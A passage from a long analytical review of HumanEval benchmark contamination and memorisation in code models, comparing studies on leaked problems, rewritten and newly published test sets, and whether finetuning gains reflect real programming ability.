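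Ordinary finetuning can also expose a weakness. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a reasoning model that had been trained many times on the same solutions, using a small set of added weights, as in LoRA. In two kinds of further finetuning, it lost about 36 and 73 points more than a comparison model that had reached similar accuracy without the repeated text. The repeatedly trained model had also become much more certain in its predictions, and this excess certainty grew with the number of passes. If this result holds for code, whether high perplexity is harmless may depend on whether anyone intends to train the model again.

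### The conflict over pass@N

The repetition experiments and those of Ruan and colleagues gave opposite results for pass@N. In the repetition experiments, Olmo3-7B's pass@N rose from 40.1% after one epoch to 73.7% after 32. In Ruan and colleagues' mathematics run, pass@N with three or more attempts was lower at epoch 10 than at epoch 3.

The two designs differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Ruan and colleagues | *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* |
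|---|---|---|
| Training solutions | Short worked answers | Long reasoning, up to 10,000 tokens |
| What they compared | Two checkpoints from one run | Separate runs |
| Number of updates | More than three times as many by the later checkpoint | The same in every run |
| Number of different examples | The same at both checkpoints | Fewer in runs with more epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00002 or 0.00003 |

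Unfinished answers probably explain a large part of the disagreement. If a model finishes 24% of its answers, only about four of its 16 attempts can be right, compared with about 14 if it finishes 89%. That increase could raise pass@N a great deal even if the finished answers became more alike. Ruan and colleagues' model could not have gained as much this way between its two checkpoints, because it already solved three-quarters of GSM8K's problems at epoch 3 and must have finished at least that share of its answers.

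The studies may also have looked at different stages of the same process. Between 16 and 32 epochs, as Qwen3-8B finished memorising its data, its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points but its pass@N fell by 9.3. Qwen3-4B's pass@N held up until 32 epochs, then fell by about nine points at 64. Ruan and colleagues described something close to this, with stable accuracy but a shrinking chance of success over many attempts. Olmo3-7B is the exception, with no clear decline in pass@N even at 128 epochs.

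To settle the matter, researchers would train the same model separately on two versions of one problem set, one with short solutions and the other with long reasoning. For each version, they would vary the number of epochs while keeping the number of updates fixed, and also save checkpoints from one long run. Whenever an answer reached the length limit, they would make the model give a final answer so that every attempt could be scored. They would need several random seeds, and they would also need coding problems with unit tests to draw any conclusions about HumanEval.

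If repetition still raised pass@N with long reasoning and lowered it with short solutions, the kind of training data would explain the conflict. If pass@N fell for both once every attempt counted, the earlier rise would have come from the model learning to finish its attempts, and Ruan and colleagues' concern about variety would apply to long reasoning as well. If pass@N fell only in the longest run, that would suggest the total amount of training was the cause, since the other runs would have repeated their examples just as often with fewer updates.

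## The view that high scores come from leaked problems

People who argue about whether rising perplexity does harm usually assume that HumanEval accuracy measures the ability to solve new problems. If a model has already trained on HumanEval's problems, its accuracy may partly reflect recall, and a rise from 37.80% to 50.61% becomes hard to interpret. On this view, readers should find out what was in the training data before interpreting a HumanEval score.

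Benchmark problems can leak into the data at any stage of training. In Ruan and colleagues' experiment, HumanEval problems could have been in Meta's pretraining data for LLaMA-3.1-8B, in the CodeFeedback data used for finetuning, or in both. Problems in the pretraining data would have helped the model before finetuning as well as after it, so they only weakly explain the gain. Problems in CodeFeedback could explain it directly.

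### How the problems get into training data

HumanEval is small and easy to copy, and copies are common on GitHub, where many developers collect code for pretraining. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* reports a search of public repositories for each of the 164 prompts. Every prompt appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99, often because someone had copied the whole dataset.

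Developers usually try to remove such copies by deleting training examples that share a long run of words or characters with a benchmark problem. This works poorly on code because renaming every variable changes a program's text but not what it does. It also misses Python solutions translated into Java or C.

HumanEval problems can also enter a company's training data through its own users. Outside researchers who test a model through the company's online service send it the HumanEval prompts, and the company may later train on a sample of this traffic. The Cohere team that searched GitHub also gave one commercial system fragments of HumanEval prompts that left the task ambiguous, and the system still returned the exact reference solution. The solution must have been in its training data, but the test doesn't show whether it came from user traffic or GitHub.

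Problems can also leak through synthetic data. Language models now write much of the data that developers use for finetuning, and a model trained on HumanEval may reword its problems when someone asks for new exercises. A developer who uses those exercises can train on leaked problems without ever downloading the benchmark.

Some recent base models, which have had only pretraining, can write out most of HumanEval. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models a few solved examples and a HumanEval problem, then let them keep writing after they had answered. In one case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a problem about adding up the character codes of capital letters, then wrote out the next four problems in the benchmark, each with its reference solution. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original.

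The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if the model wrote the full prompt and the full reference solution, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. By this standard, 96.3% of HumanEval had leaked into the ERNIE model and 73.8% into Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base were 9.1% and 6.7%.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's score, counting every leaked problem as wrong. The ERNIE model's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66%. This greatly underestimates its ability, because only six problems could still count as correct, and it solved all six. It would probably have solved many of the others without having seen them. A low leakage figure doesn't rule out training on leaked problems, since a model trained on reworded copies may not be able to reproduce the original text.

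### Solutions in public training data

When the pretraining data is public, researchers can search it directly. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched the GitHub part of the Pile and the Python part of StarCoderData for the reference solutions to HumanEval and to 500 problems from MBPP, a similar benchmark of short Python tasks. They compared the results with the accuracy of models trained on each dataset.

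The researchers compared each reference solution with every stretch of text of the same length in the training files, scoring each stretch by how few edits would turn it into the solution. They then ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming classes that compares the structure of two programs and ignores variable names. They kept the higher of each match's two scores and counted a solution as "seen" if its best match scored 100 out of 100.

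Using both scores found copies that either score alone would have missed. One MBPP solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different, and a function in StarCoderData does the same thing with different names. The pair scored 79 for text and 93 for structure. In another case, someone had turned most of a copied solution into comments, so the text score was 91 and the structure score was 0.

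| Training data | HumanEval solutions seen | MBPP solutions seen |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | 18 of 500 (3.6%) |
| StarCoderData | 31 of 164 (18.9%) | 104 of 500 (20.8%) |

StarCoderBase-15.5B, which trained on StarCoderData, solved 64.5% of the HumanEval problems with seen solutions and 22.6% of the rest. CodeGen-NL-16B, which trained on the Pile, solved 60.0% and 8.3%.

These gaps could arise without leaked problems, because short, standard functions are both easier to write and more likely to appear in a large collection of code. The solution to the string-length problem, `return len(string)`, must appear in many files that have nothing to do with HumanEval.

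To test whether the problems with leaked solutions were simply easier, Riddell and colleagues also looked at how a model trained on a different collection did on them. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with solutions in StarCoderData, its training data, and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which had not trained on StarCoderData, solved 11.5% of those 104 problems and 21.7% of the rest. The 104 problems were therefore not easier in general, and StarCoderBase probably did better on them because of its training data.

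The same comparison is less clear on HumanEval. CodeGen-NL solved 48.4% of the 31 problems with solutions in StarCoderData and 6.8% of the rest, but the Pile also contains solutions to 16 of those 31. The published percentages imply that it solved at least three (20%) and at most seven of the 15 problems with solutions only in StarCoderData. It solved at most 7% of the problems with solutions in neither collection. With so few problems, this is only weak evidence that HumanEval problems with public solutions are easier than average. If so, the gap between 64.5% and 22.6% overstates the effect of leakage.

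A model can also fail a problem even when its solution appears many times in the training data. The task in one MBPP problem is to find the closest number smaller than n, and the solution returns n − 1. StarCoderData contains at least ten close matches to this solution, yet StarCoderBase wrote a program that rounds down to a multiple of ten. A line of code is little help if nothing connects it to the problem description, so a copy of the whole benchmark, with prompts and solutions together, should help a model more than scattered matches.

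### Finetuning on reworded problems

Removing the matches and retraining the models would have been a better test, but Riddell and colleagues could not afford it. Finetuning costs much less, so Yang, Chiang and colleagues used it to leak the problems on purpose in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They had a language model rewrite HumanEval with different wording, variable names and code, and translate it into other programming languages. They then finetuned two CodeLlama models on these versions.

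| Finetuning data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded, in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0%. Even the C translations, which contained no Python solutions, raised accuracy by 12 or 13 points, about as much as CodeFeedback did in Ruan and colleagues' experiment. However, the researchers did not finetune the models on a similar number of unrelated exercises for comparison, so part of the gain may have come from practice at completing short functions rather than from knowing the problems.

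The researchers also tested several ways of detecting the reworded problems. A search for runs of ten matching words found none of them, as expected, because the researchers had kept rewriting each problem until a check of this kind no longer flagged it. The experiment shows that rewording can hide a problem from string matching, but it doesn't measure how often accidental rewording does so.

Their own detector finds the training examples closest in meaning to each test problem, then uses GPT-4 to judge whether any of them is the same problem reworded. It was almost always right on the reworded Python problems and nearly as good on the translations. In real datasets, it flagged reworded versions of 31 HumanEval problems in a sample of the Stack, the collection that StarCoderData comes from, and of 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model.

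One CodeAlpaca example is to sum the numbers from 1 to n. HumanEval's reference solution to the same problem is `return sum(range(n + 1))`, while the CodeAlpaca answer adds the numbers in a loop. A leaked problem with a different solution, like this one, could raise both accuracy and perplexity.

It is debatable whether this example counts as a leak, because adding up the numbers from 1 to n is a standard beginner's exercise that someone who had never heard of HumanEval could have written. The example would have the same effect on the score whether or not it came from HumanEval.

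### Loss and accuracy as the number of copies grows

Finetuning only on test problems is a very concentrated form of leakage. In pretraining, leaked problems are a tiny share of the data, and it is less obvious how many copies it takes to change a model's score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* using MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set added.

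With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on clean data. At about 100 copies, it jumped to near its maximum. The loss on the reference solutions fell much sooner. To describe it, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where C is the amount of computation used in pretraining and R is the number of copies. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss approaches it. With no copies, E was 3.594, which is a perplexity of about 36. With 316 copies, it was 0.0347, a perplexity of about 1.04. A single copy was enough to bring almost every model's actual loss below 3.594. The clean limit is an extrapolation from five small models, so its exact value is uncertain.

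Exact copies thus lowered perplexity long before they raised accuracy, which makes them an unlikely explanation for Ruan and colleagues' HumanEval result.

The figure of 100 copies may not apply to HumanEval. These models were too small to do competition mathematics, so they could succeed only by reciting a long solution, and their accuracy fell to about zero when the researchers reworded the problems. A model that can already partly solve a problem may need fewer copies. HumanEval's solutions are also shorter, which makes them easier to recite. At 316 copies, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of around 400 tokens.

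Schaeffer and colleagues also finetuned their models on MATH's training set, which contains different problems. Finetuning lowered the test loss when the pretraining data had fewer than ten copies of the test set, and raised it when there were more than ten. Yet on altered problems that the models had never seen, finetuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the test solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect where test loss rose.

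Something similar could have happened on HumanEval. LLaMA-3.1-8B started with a perplexity of only 1.66 on the reference solutions. If that figure was low partly because the pretraining data contained copies of the solutions, finetuning on CodeFeedback could have raised it by making the model forget them. The rise in perplexity therefore doesn't prove that no problems had leaked into the pretraining data. But forgetting solutions would not improve accuracy, and simple Python functions may be predictable enough to give a perplexity of 1.66 without any leakage.

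### Training on similar exercises

Training data can also raise a HumanEval score without containing any HumanEval problems. Qin and colleagues use "benchleaking" for training on the test problems and "benchmaxxing" for training on examples that developers made to resemble them.

Finetuning on exercises that resemble HumanEval problems can raise accuracy a lot. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pretrained phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, on filtered code and synthetic textbooks, after which it scored 29% on HumanEval. They then finetuned it on CodeExercises, about 880,000 short Python exercises written by GPT-3.5. Much like a HumanEval problem, each exercise has the opening of a function, a description of what it should do, and a solution. Accuracy rose to 50.6%, well above most of the far larger models available at the time.

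The researchers first checked for leaked problems by searching for runs of 13 matching words. They found matches for four HumanEval problems, all false alarms. They then deleted exercises whose code resembled a HumanEval solution in meaning and structure, and repeated the finetuning. Accuracy was still 50.6% after they deleted the 42,500 closest matches, and 45.1% after they deleted 354,000 exercises, or 40% of the set. Even the larger deletion left about three-quarters of the original gain, so close copies can't account for most of it.

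They also compared accuracy on the 71 HumanEval problems that have a very close match in CodeExercises with accuracy on the 93 that don't. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, had not trained on CodeExercises, so its accuracy on each group indicates how hard those problems are.

| Model | 71 problems with a close match | 93 other problems | All 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 81.7% | 26.9% | 50.6% |
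| phi-1 without the closest matches | 74.6% | 32.3% | 50.6% |
| StarCoder | 57.7% | 29.0% | 41.5% |

StarCoder scored 29 points higher on the 71 problems that resembled phi-1's exercises than on the other 93, so the 71 are easier. But the gap for phi-1 was 55 points. All of phi-1's lead over StarCoder came from the 71 problems, and it was slightly behind on the 93. When trained without the closest matches, phi-1 solved five fewer of the 71 problems and five more of the 93.

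Gunasekar and colleagues also had a separate team write 50 unusual problems, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Finetuning on the exercises raised phi-1's score from 37% to 52%, so it had learned something that applied beyond familiar problems. However, StarCoder scored 51%, though it had been 17 points behind phi-1 on HumanEval without the special prompt used for the table above.

The Cohere team found less sign of general improvement when it added Evol-Instruct data to the finetuning of one of its Command R models. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* reports that the HumanEval score rose by 9% and the MBPP score by 2%, while the score on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems the company had commissioned, did not change. The Evol-Instruct prompts were much closer in meaning to HumanEval's than to LBPP's, which fits the idea that the added data prepared the model for HumanEval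 in particular. But LBPP is harder than HumanEval, and with 161 problems its standard error is close to four points, so a small real improvement could easily go undetected.

### How far the benefit spreads

A leaked problem may also raise scores on other problems in the same benchmark. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* using "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that set the same task as a test problem in different words, set a more general version of it, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They searched the publicly released training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least one semantic duplicate of every MBPP problem they checked. Seven published or standard filtering methods together removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

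They then finetuned Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of 210 MBPP problems and tested it on those problems, on the other half of MBPP, and on HumanEval.

| Finetuning data | MBPP problems it covered | Other MBPP problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar text that set different tasks | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

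Exact copies helped mainly on the problems they covered. Reworded versions helped almost as much on other MBPP problems as on the ones they covered, and raised HumanEval accuracy by nearly 12 points, even though the data contained no HumanEval problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" when it spreads within a benchmark but not to related ones. Their results on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories, fit that definition, but the MBPP results don't. Either the reworded problems taught the model to write short Python functions better in general, or MBPP and HumanEval are so similar that training on one improves scores on the other.

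Those experiments used only duplicates. To imitate a more realistic dataset, the researchers also finetuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by reworded MuSR problems. After ten epochs, the models trained on the mixed data outscored those trained on the ordinary examples alone by 10 to 11 points on MuSR problems that the duplicates did not cover. For Olmo 3, part of this difference came from a decline in the model trained on clean data, and there was no difference after five epochs. The two Qwen models did not have this complication.

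Ruan and colleagues also trained for ten epochs on 10,000 examples. Wang, He and colleagues removed 3.4% of CodeFeedback as suspect, which is not far below the 5% in this experiment. MuSR is not a coding test, so the effect on HumanEval could be larger or smaller. But if leakage improves results on other problems too, a score that leaves out the leaked problems will still be somewhat inflated.

### Practice as legitimate learning

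One reply is that practice on similar problems is how learning works. Developers want models that can turn a short description into a working function, and the obvious way to teach this is to train on many examples. Chen and colleagues did this when they introduced HumanEval, finetuning Codex on problems formatted like HumanEval prompts. There may also be a limited number of short, self-contained programming tasks, as *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* suggests. If a dataset covers most of them, it hardly matters for those tasks whether the model has memorised the answers or learned a general method.

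Spiesberger and colleagues accept much of this objection. They agree that a model that generalised poorly could still be very useful if its developers had included every common task in its training data. But they think the developers should then say openly that the test is no longer separate from the training data. They also doubt that a model which fills in the gaps between familiar examples will do as well on unfamiliar ones.

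How much leakage matters depends on what the score is used for. Someone who needs a model to write routine functions has little reason to care how it learned to write them, but someone comparing two training methods has more reason, since one method can appear better merely because its dataset was closer to the test.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish practice on the kind of task in a benchmark from training on its test problems. They do not regard practice on the task as cheating, but they worry that one model may outscore another only because it has had more of it. They propose finetuning all the models on the same task data before comparing them, an approach known as train-before-test.

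This removes some of the unfairness, but the results depend on the data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that finetuning one base model on different reasoning datasets can lead to very different scores. A benchmark's own training data can also be unsuitable. MMLU's training data, for example, focuses on reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge. HumanEval has no training set, so the evaluator would have to choose one, and a collection such as CodeFeedback could contain leaked problems.

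The most useful check on Ruan and colleagues' experiment would be to remove the training examples that resemble HumanEval and finetune again, as Gunasekar and colleagues did with phi-1. Wang, He and colleagues came close to doing this with LLaMA3-8B and their version of CodeFeedback. With the suspect examples removed, their model still scored 56.7%, well above the 37.80% that the closely related LLaMA-3.1-8B scored before any finetuning. Their settings and data differed from Ruan and colleagues', but the result suggests that leaked problems account for only part of what CodeFeedback adds to a HumanEval score.

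## Do the gains hold on rewritten and new problems?

If a model has gained accuracy by remembering solutions, the gain should disappear when the problems change enough to need different solutions, whereas a gain in programming ability should remain. Researchers can therefore check a HumanEval score by altering the problems or using new ones, although a lower score may only mean that the replacements are harder.

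### What memorisation looks like on rewritten problems

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, study what happens when a familiar-looking problem needs different code. In an earlier version of the paper, they finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to memorise 226 problems from MBPP+, a version of the MBPP benchmark with more tests. They tested it on the same problems in three forms, and on MBPP+ problems left out of training.

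| Test | At the start | At epoch 60 | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 226 training problems | 61.5% | 94.2% | +74 |
| The same problems, reworded | 62.8% | 92.5% | +67 |
| The same problems, rewritten to need different code | 44.2% | 42.9% | −3 |
| Held-out problems | 56.1% | 45.6% | – |

The model solved 74 more of the problems it had trained on, and almost none of that gain carried over to the rewritten versions.

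The reworded problems gave no sign of memorisation because their solutions had not changed. A model could pass them by recognising the problem and recalling its solution, or by having learned to program better. A high score therefore rules out only memorisation that depends on the exact original wording.

One MBPP+ problem asks for a number in binary, so 8 should give "1000". The rewritten version asks for the digits in reverse order, so 8 should give "0001", and a model that repeats the original solution will fail. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a larger model that had not had this extra finetuning, solved the original problem and failed the rewritten one.

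The rewritten problems are a demanding test because each one closely resembles a problem that the model has practised 60 times with a different answer. A model could improve at programming and still give the practised answer. Accuracy also fell on the held-out problems, which don't have this difficulty. The held-out test had at most 152 MBPP+ problems, so each of its scores has a standard error of at least four points, and the size of the fall is uncertain.

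The rewritten problems also seem to have been harder from the start, since the model scored 17 points lower on them before this finetuning. That gap could reflect real difficulty, or the model could have seen the originals in pretraining. Neither possibility explains why the gap then grew. To measure the growth, one can subtract the change on the rewritten problems from the change on the originals:

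$$\Delta = \bigl[A_{\text{orig}}(t) - A_{\text{orig}}(0)\bigr] - \bigl[A_{\text{rew}}(t) - A_{\text{rew}}(0)\bigr]$$

Here A is accuracy and t is the epoch. In this experiment, Δ is 32.7 − (−1.3), or 34 points. A fixed difference in difficulty cancels out only roughly, because the same improvement in ability can add more points on one set than on another.

This model trained on the benchmark's own problems, whereas Ruan and colleagues' model trained on other coding data. The experiment therefore shows that rewritten problems can reveal memorisation, but it doesn't show that memorisation explains the HumanEval result.

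### The Harmful Memorization Index

The latest version of the paper combines two measurements in a Harmful Memorization Index (HMI), previously called the Memorization Risk Index. GPT-5 changed one piece of logic in each reference solution from MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose problems involve many software libraries, and then wrote a description to match the new code. The researchers ran every new solution against new tests, and four experienced programmers reviewed the pairs of original and new problems. They judged 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs similar in difficulty. In the remaining pairs, the new problems were split about evenly between harder and easier.

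The first measurement is how closely the model's answer to a rewritten problem resembles the *original* reference solution. The researchers average two scores between 0 and 1, one comparing the structure of the programs and the other based on how many token edits would turn one into the other. The second measurement is the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{RAD} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{A_{\text{rew}}}{A_{\text{orig}}}\right), \qquad \text{HMI} = \text{Sim} \times \text{RAD}$$

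Sim is the average resemblance between the model's answers and the old solutions over all the rewritten problems. The index multiplies Sim by the loss in accuracy, so it is high only when the model both loses accuracy and keeps writing something like the old solution. Resemblance alone is often harmless, since correct programs for similar tasks share a lot of code.

On MBPP+, the simpler benchmark, larger models generally lost less accuracy when the problems were rewritten. The smallest Qwen2.5 Instruct model, with 0.5 billion parameters, dropped from 40.2% on the original problems to 29.4% on the rewritten ones. The 32-billion-parameter model rose slightly, from 75.1% to 77.3%, so its index was zero. On BigCodeBench, the same model fell from 44.0% to 27.0%. It scored 40.7% when GPT-5 only reworded the problems, so the new wording accounts for little of the drop.

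The researchers also compared supervised finetuning with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. In this experiment, the model received a reward only when its program passed every test. They trained on four-fifths of BigCodeBench and tested on the remaining 228 problems. The problem counts below are calculated from the published rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Original problems solved | Rewritten problems solved | Resemblance to original solution | HMI |
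|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 37 | 0.19 | 0.072 |
| Supervised finetuning | 63 | 35 | 0.41 | 0.182 |
| PPO | 61 | 39 | 0.22 | 0.080 |

The index more than doubled after supervised finetuning and hardly changed after PPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO offers a better balance between accuracy and harmful memorisation. For this model, though, the two methods differ by only four rewritten problems out of 228, which could easily be chance. Most of the increase in the index comes from the resemblance score. Supervised finetuning, unlike PPO, teaches a model to imitate reference solutions from the same benchmark, so the model's programs may pick up the style of those solutions whether or not the programs are correct.

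The paper also has a version of the index that counts only problems the model originally solved and combines resemblance with failure on each one. This better indicates whether the model fails *by* repeating an old solution. But the researchers warn that neither version shows that a problem was in the training data, because a model may also fail by misunderstanding the change.

### More tests for the same problems

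A HumanEval score can also be too high because the benchmark's tests miss mistakes. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which adds tests to an existing benchmark. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each HumanEval problem, and a program varied them to make about 1,000 more. The researchers compared the output of each generated program with that of a corrected reference solution. The result, HumanEval+, has the same 164 problems with an average of 764 tests each, up from fewer than ten.

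The extra tests caught many wrong programs. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and CodeLlama-34B's fell from 51.8% to 42.7%. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the elements two lists share, in sorted order. Its program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests happened to miss this.

HumanEval+ can't show whether a model has memorised a correct solution, because that solution will pass any number of valid tests. A memorised solution fails only if it was wrong to begin with. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, of which ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. A model that reproduced every reference solution could therefore fail up to 18 problems on HumanEval+, but would still score at least 89%.

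These defects also affect perplexity. One reference solution is meant to check whether a date is valid, but it rejects 31 December 1999 because a pair of brackets is missing. A model that has learned to write this function correctly should give less probability to the reference solution. Because 11% of the reference solutions are defective, a small part of any rise in HumanEval perplexity could reflect better programming.

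Running Ruan and colleagues' checkpoints on HumanEval+ would show whether their model's solutions to the 21 additional problems were sound, but not how the model learned to solve them.

### Altered versions of HumanEval

To test for memorisation, researchers have to change the problems themselves. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, did this with EvoEval, a collection of 828 problems that GPT-4 made from HumanEval and the researchers checked by hand. Two sets of 164 only reword the original descriptions. The other five have 100 problems each, and require new solutions:

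- *Subtle* makes a small change, such as counting only lowercase vowels where the original counts all vowels.
- *Difficult* adds requirements or reasoning steps.
- *Creative* puts the problem in an unusual story.
- *Combine* merges two problems into one.
- *Tool use* supplies helper functions that the model can call.

Across 51 models, accuracy on these five sets was on average 39.4% lower than on HumanEval, in relative terms. This average is weak evidence about memorisation because the drop varied widely between sets. It was 78.1% on Combine and 58.7% on Difficult, which the researchers designed to be harder, but only 5.0% on Subtle.

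Subtle is the fairest comparison because its problems are about as hard as the originals. The 5.0% figure understates the drop, since the 100 problems that GPT-4 changed were easier than HumanEval as a whole. The models' scores were 24.0% lower than on the original versions of those 100 problems. Such a large drop from small changes is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

Instruction-tuned models (those finetuned to follow requests) were more sensitive to the changes than base models. They scored 7.6% lower on Subtle than on the full HumanEval, while base models scored less than 1% lower. Rewording alone lowered the instruction-tuned models' scores by 3.4% to 4.0% and slightly raised those of the base models. Xia and colleagues see this as a sign that the instruction-tuned models had overfitted to HumanEval's descriptions. But the two groups received their prompts in different formats, which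 may have affected how they responded to the rewording.

To see whether gains from finetuning hold, it is most useful to compare a base model with its own finetuned version. The published scores allow this for three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, a family of open coding models. The table shows how many percentage points higher the instruction-tuned version scored than the base model.

| Model size | HumanEval | Subtle | Difficult | Creative | Combine | Tool use |
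|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +33.5 | +26 | +14 | +6 | +9 | −1 |
| 6.7 billion | +29.3 | +14 | +19 | +13 | +13 | −4 |
| 33 billion | +27.4 | +20 | +21 | +24 | +20 | +3 |

The models kept much of their gain on the subtly changed problems, from about half for the middle model to more than three-quarters for the smallest. The largest model also kept most of its gain on the Difficult, Creative and Combine sets. Recall of HumanEval solutions could not produce these improvements, but it could explain some of the difference between the HumanEval column and the others. Each altered set has only 100 problems, so a single score has a standard error of up to five points, and the smaller differences between columns could easily be due to chance.

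The gains almost disappeared on the tool-use problems. Xia and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuning data consists mostly of self-contained snippets, which give a model little practice at using functions someone else wrote. If so, the limited range of what the model learned would explain the result, even if it had not memorised any particular problem.

### When altered problems are harder

When a model does worse on a new benchmark, the new problems may simply be more complex. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) raise this objection in *DyCodeEval* and address it by changing only the setting of HumanEval and MBPP problems. For example, a task about splitting a string into words becomes one about extracting keywords from social media posts for a recommendation system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new versions and checked that the old solution still worked, and people then verified them. Some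 models did much worse on the new versions, which the researchers take as a sign of possible contamination.

This design keeps the programming difficulty the same, but the new descriptions are longer and contain irrelevant detail, so they may be harder to understand. The old solution also remains correct, so a model that recognises the original problem can still use a memorised answer, as it can with simple rewording.

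Rewriting can also make problems easier. Many models scored lower on *RePro* (2026), a set of rewritten mathematics problems with computer-checked proofs, but some scored higher, often because the new versions stated their conditions more clearly. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level. The size of a model's loss barely correlated with how much the wording or the numbers had changed, and correlated only weakly with the complexity of the solution.

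In *RepoReasoner* (2026), models had to predict a program's output rather than write code. Every model did worse when the researchers rewrote the code without changing its logic. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but unfamiliar code may also be harder to follow.

A lower score on its own therefore doesn't show whether the model had memorised the original problems or the altered ones are harder. It helps to compare different models on the same altered problems, or one model's scores on them before and after finetuning. The second comparison is more useful here because the HumanEval result is also about changes during finetuning.

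### Problems published after training

Researchers can avoid leaked problems more directly by using ones that didn't exist when the model was trained. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded when each one appeared. Evaluators can then limit a model's test to problems that appeared after its training data ends.

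Some scores fell sharply on newer problems. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder base model solved about 60% of the problems that the contest site LeetCode published in May 2023, but almost none of those from September, when the model was released. The collection has only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so monthly scores vary a lot, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

Leaked LeetCode problems would explain the DeepSeek models' drop better than harder problems in September would. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models showed no comparable drop over the same months, and the DeepSeek models' results were fairly stable on problems from another site, AtCoder.

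Jain and colleagues then compared scores on HumanEval+ with scores on the easy contest problems in LiveCodeBench, using only problems from September 2023 onwards. The correlation was 0.72, and the models fell into two groups. Base models and commercial models did about equally well on both tests, while many finetuned open models did well on HumanEval+ and poorly on LiveCodeBench. The instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems.

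This is the best evidence that finetuning can raise HumanEval scores more than general coding ability. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because the two tests were about equally hard for the base models. But HumanEval solutions are short functions, while the contest problems, besides being newer, have longer descriptions and often require a program that reads its own input. Jain and colleagues suggest that the open models' finetuning data may not have been varied enough.

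The small DeepSeek-Coder model's EvoEval results support that explanation. Instruction tuning raised its score by 26 points on subtly changed HumanEval problems, so it could do more than repeat official solutions. It had apparently learned to write HumanEval-like functions without becoming as good at other kinds of problem. Training on data similar to the benchmark would have this effect even if the data contained no leaked problems.

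Instruction tuning also helped on new problems, raising the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder's LiveCodeBench score by 7.3 points, to 23.6%. The model gained far more on HumanEval, 27.4 points, but its base version also started much lower on LiveCodeBench. As a share of the base model's score, the gain was about 45% on LiveCodeBench and 54% on HumanEval. Whether most of a gain held can therefore depend on whether it is measured in points or relative to the starting score.

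### Accuracy before memorisation

Testing a model on rewritten and new problems after training shows whether a gain has held. Kang, Setlur and colleagues developed a measure for mathematics, pre-memorisation accuracy, which is meant to predict this from how well the model solved its training problems before it memorised their solutions.

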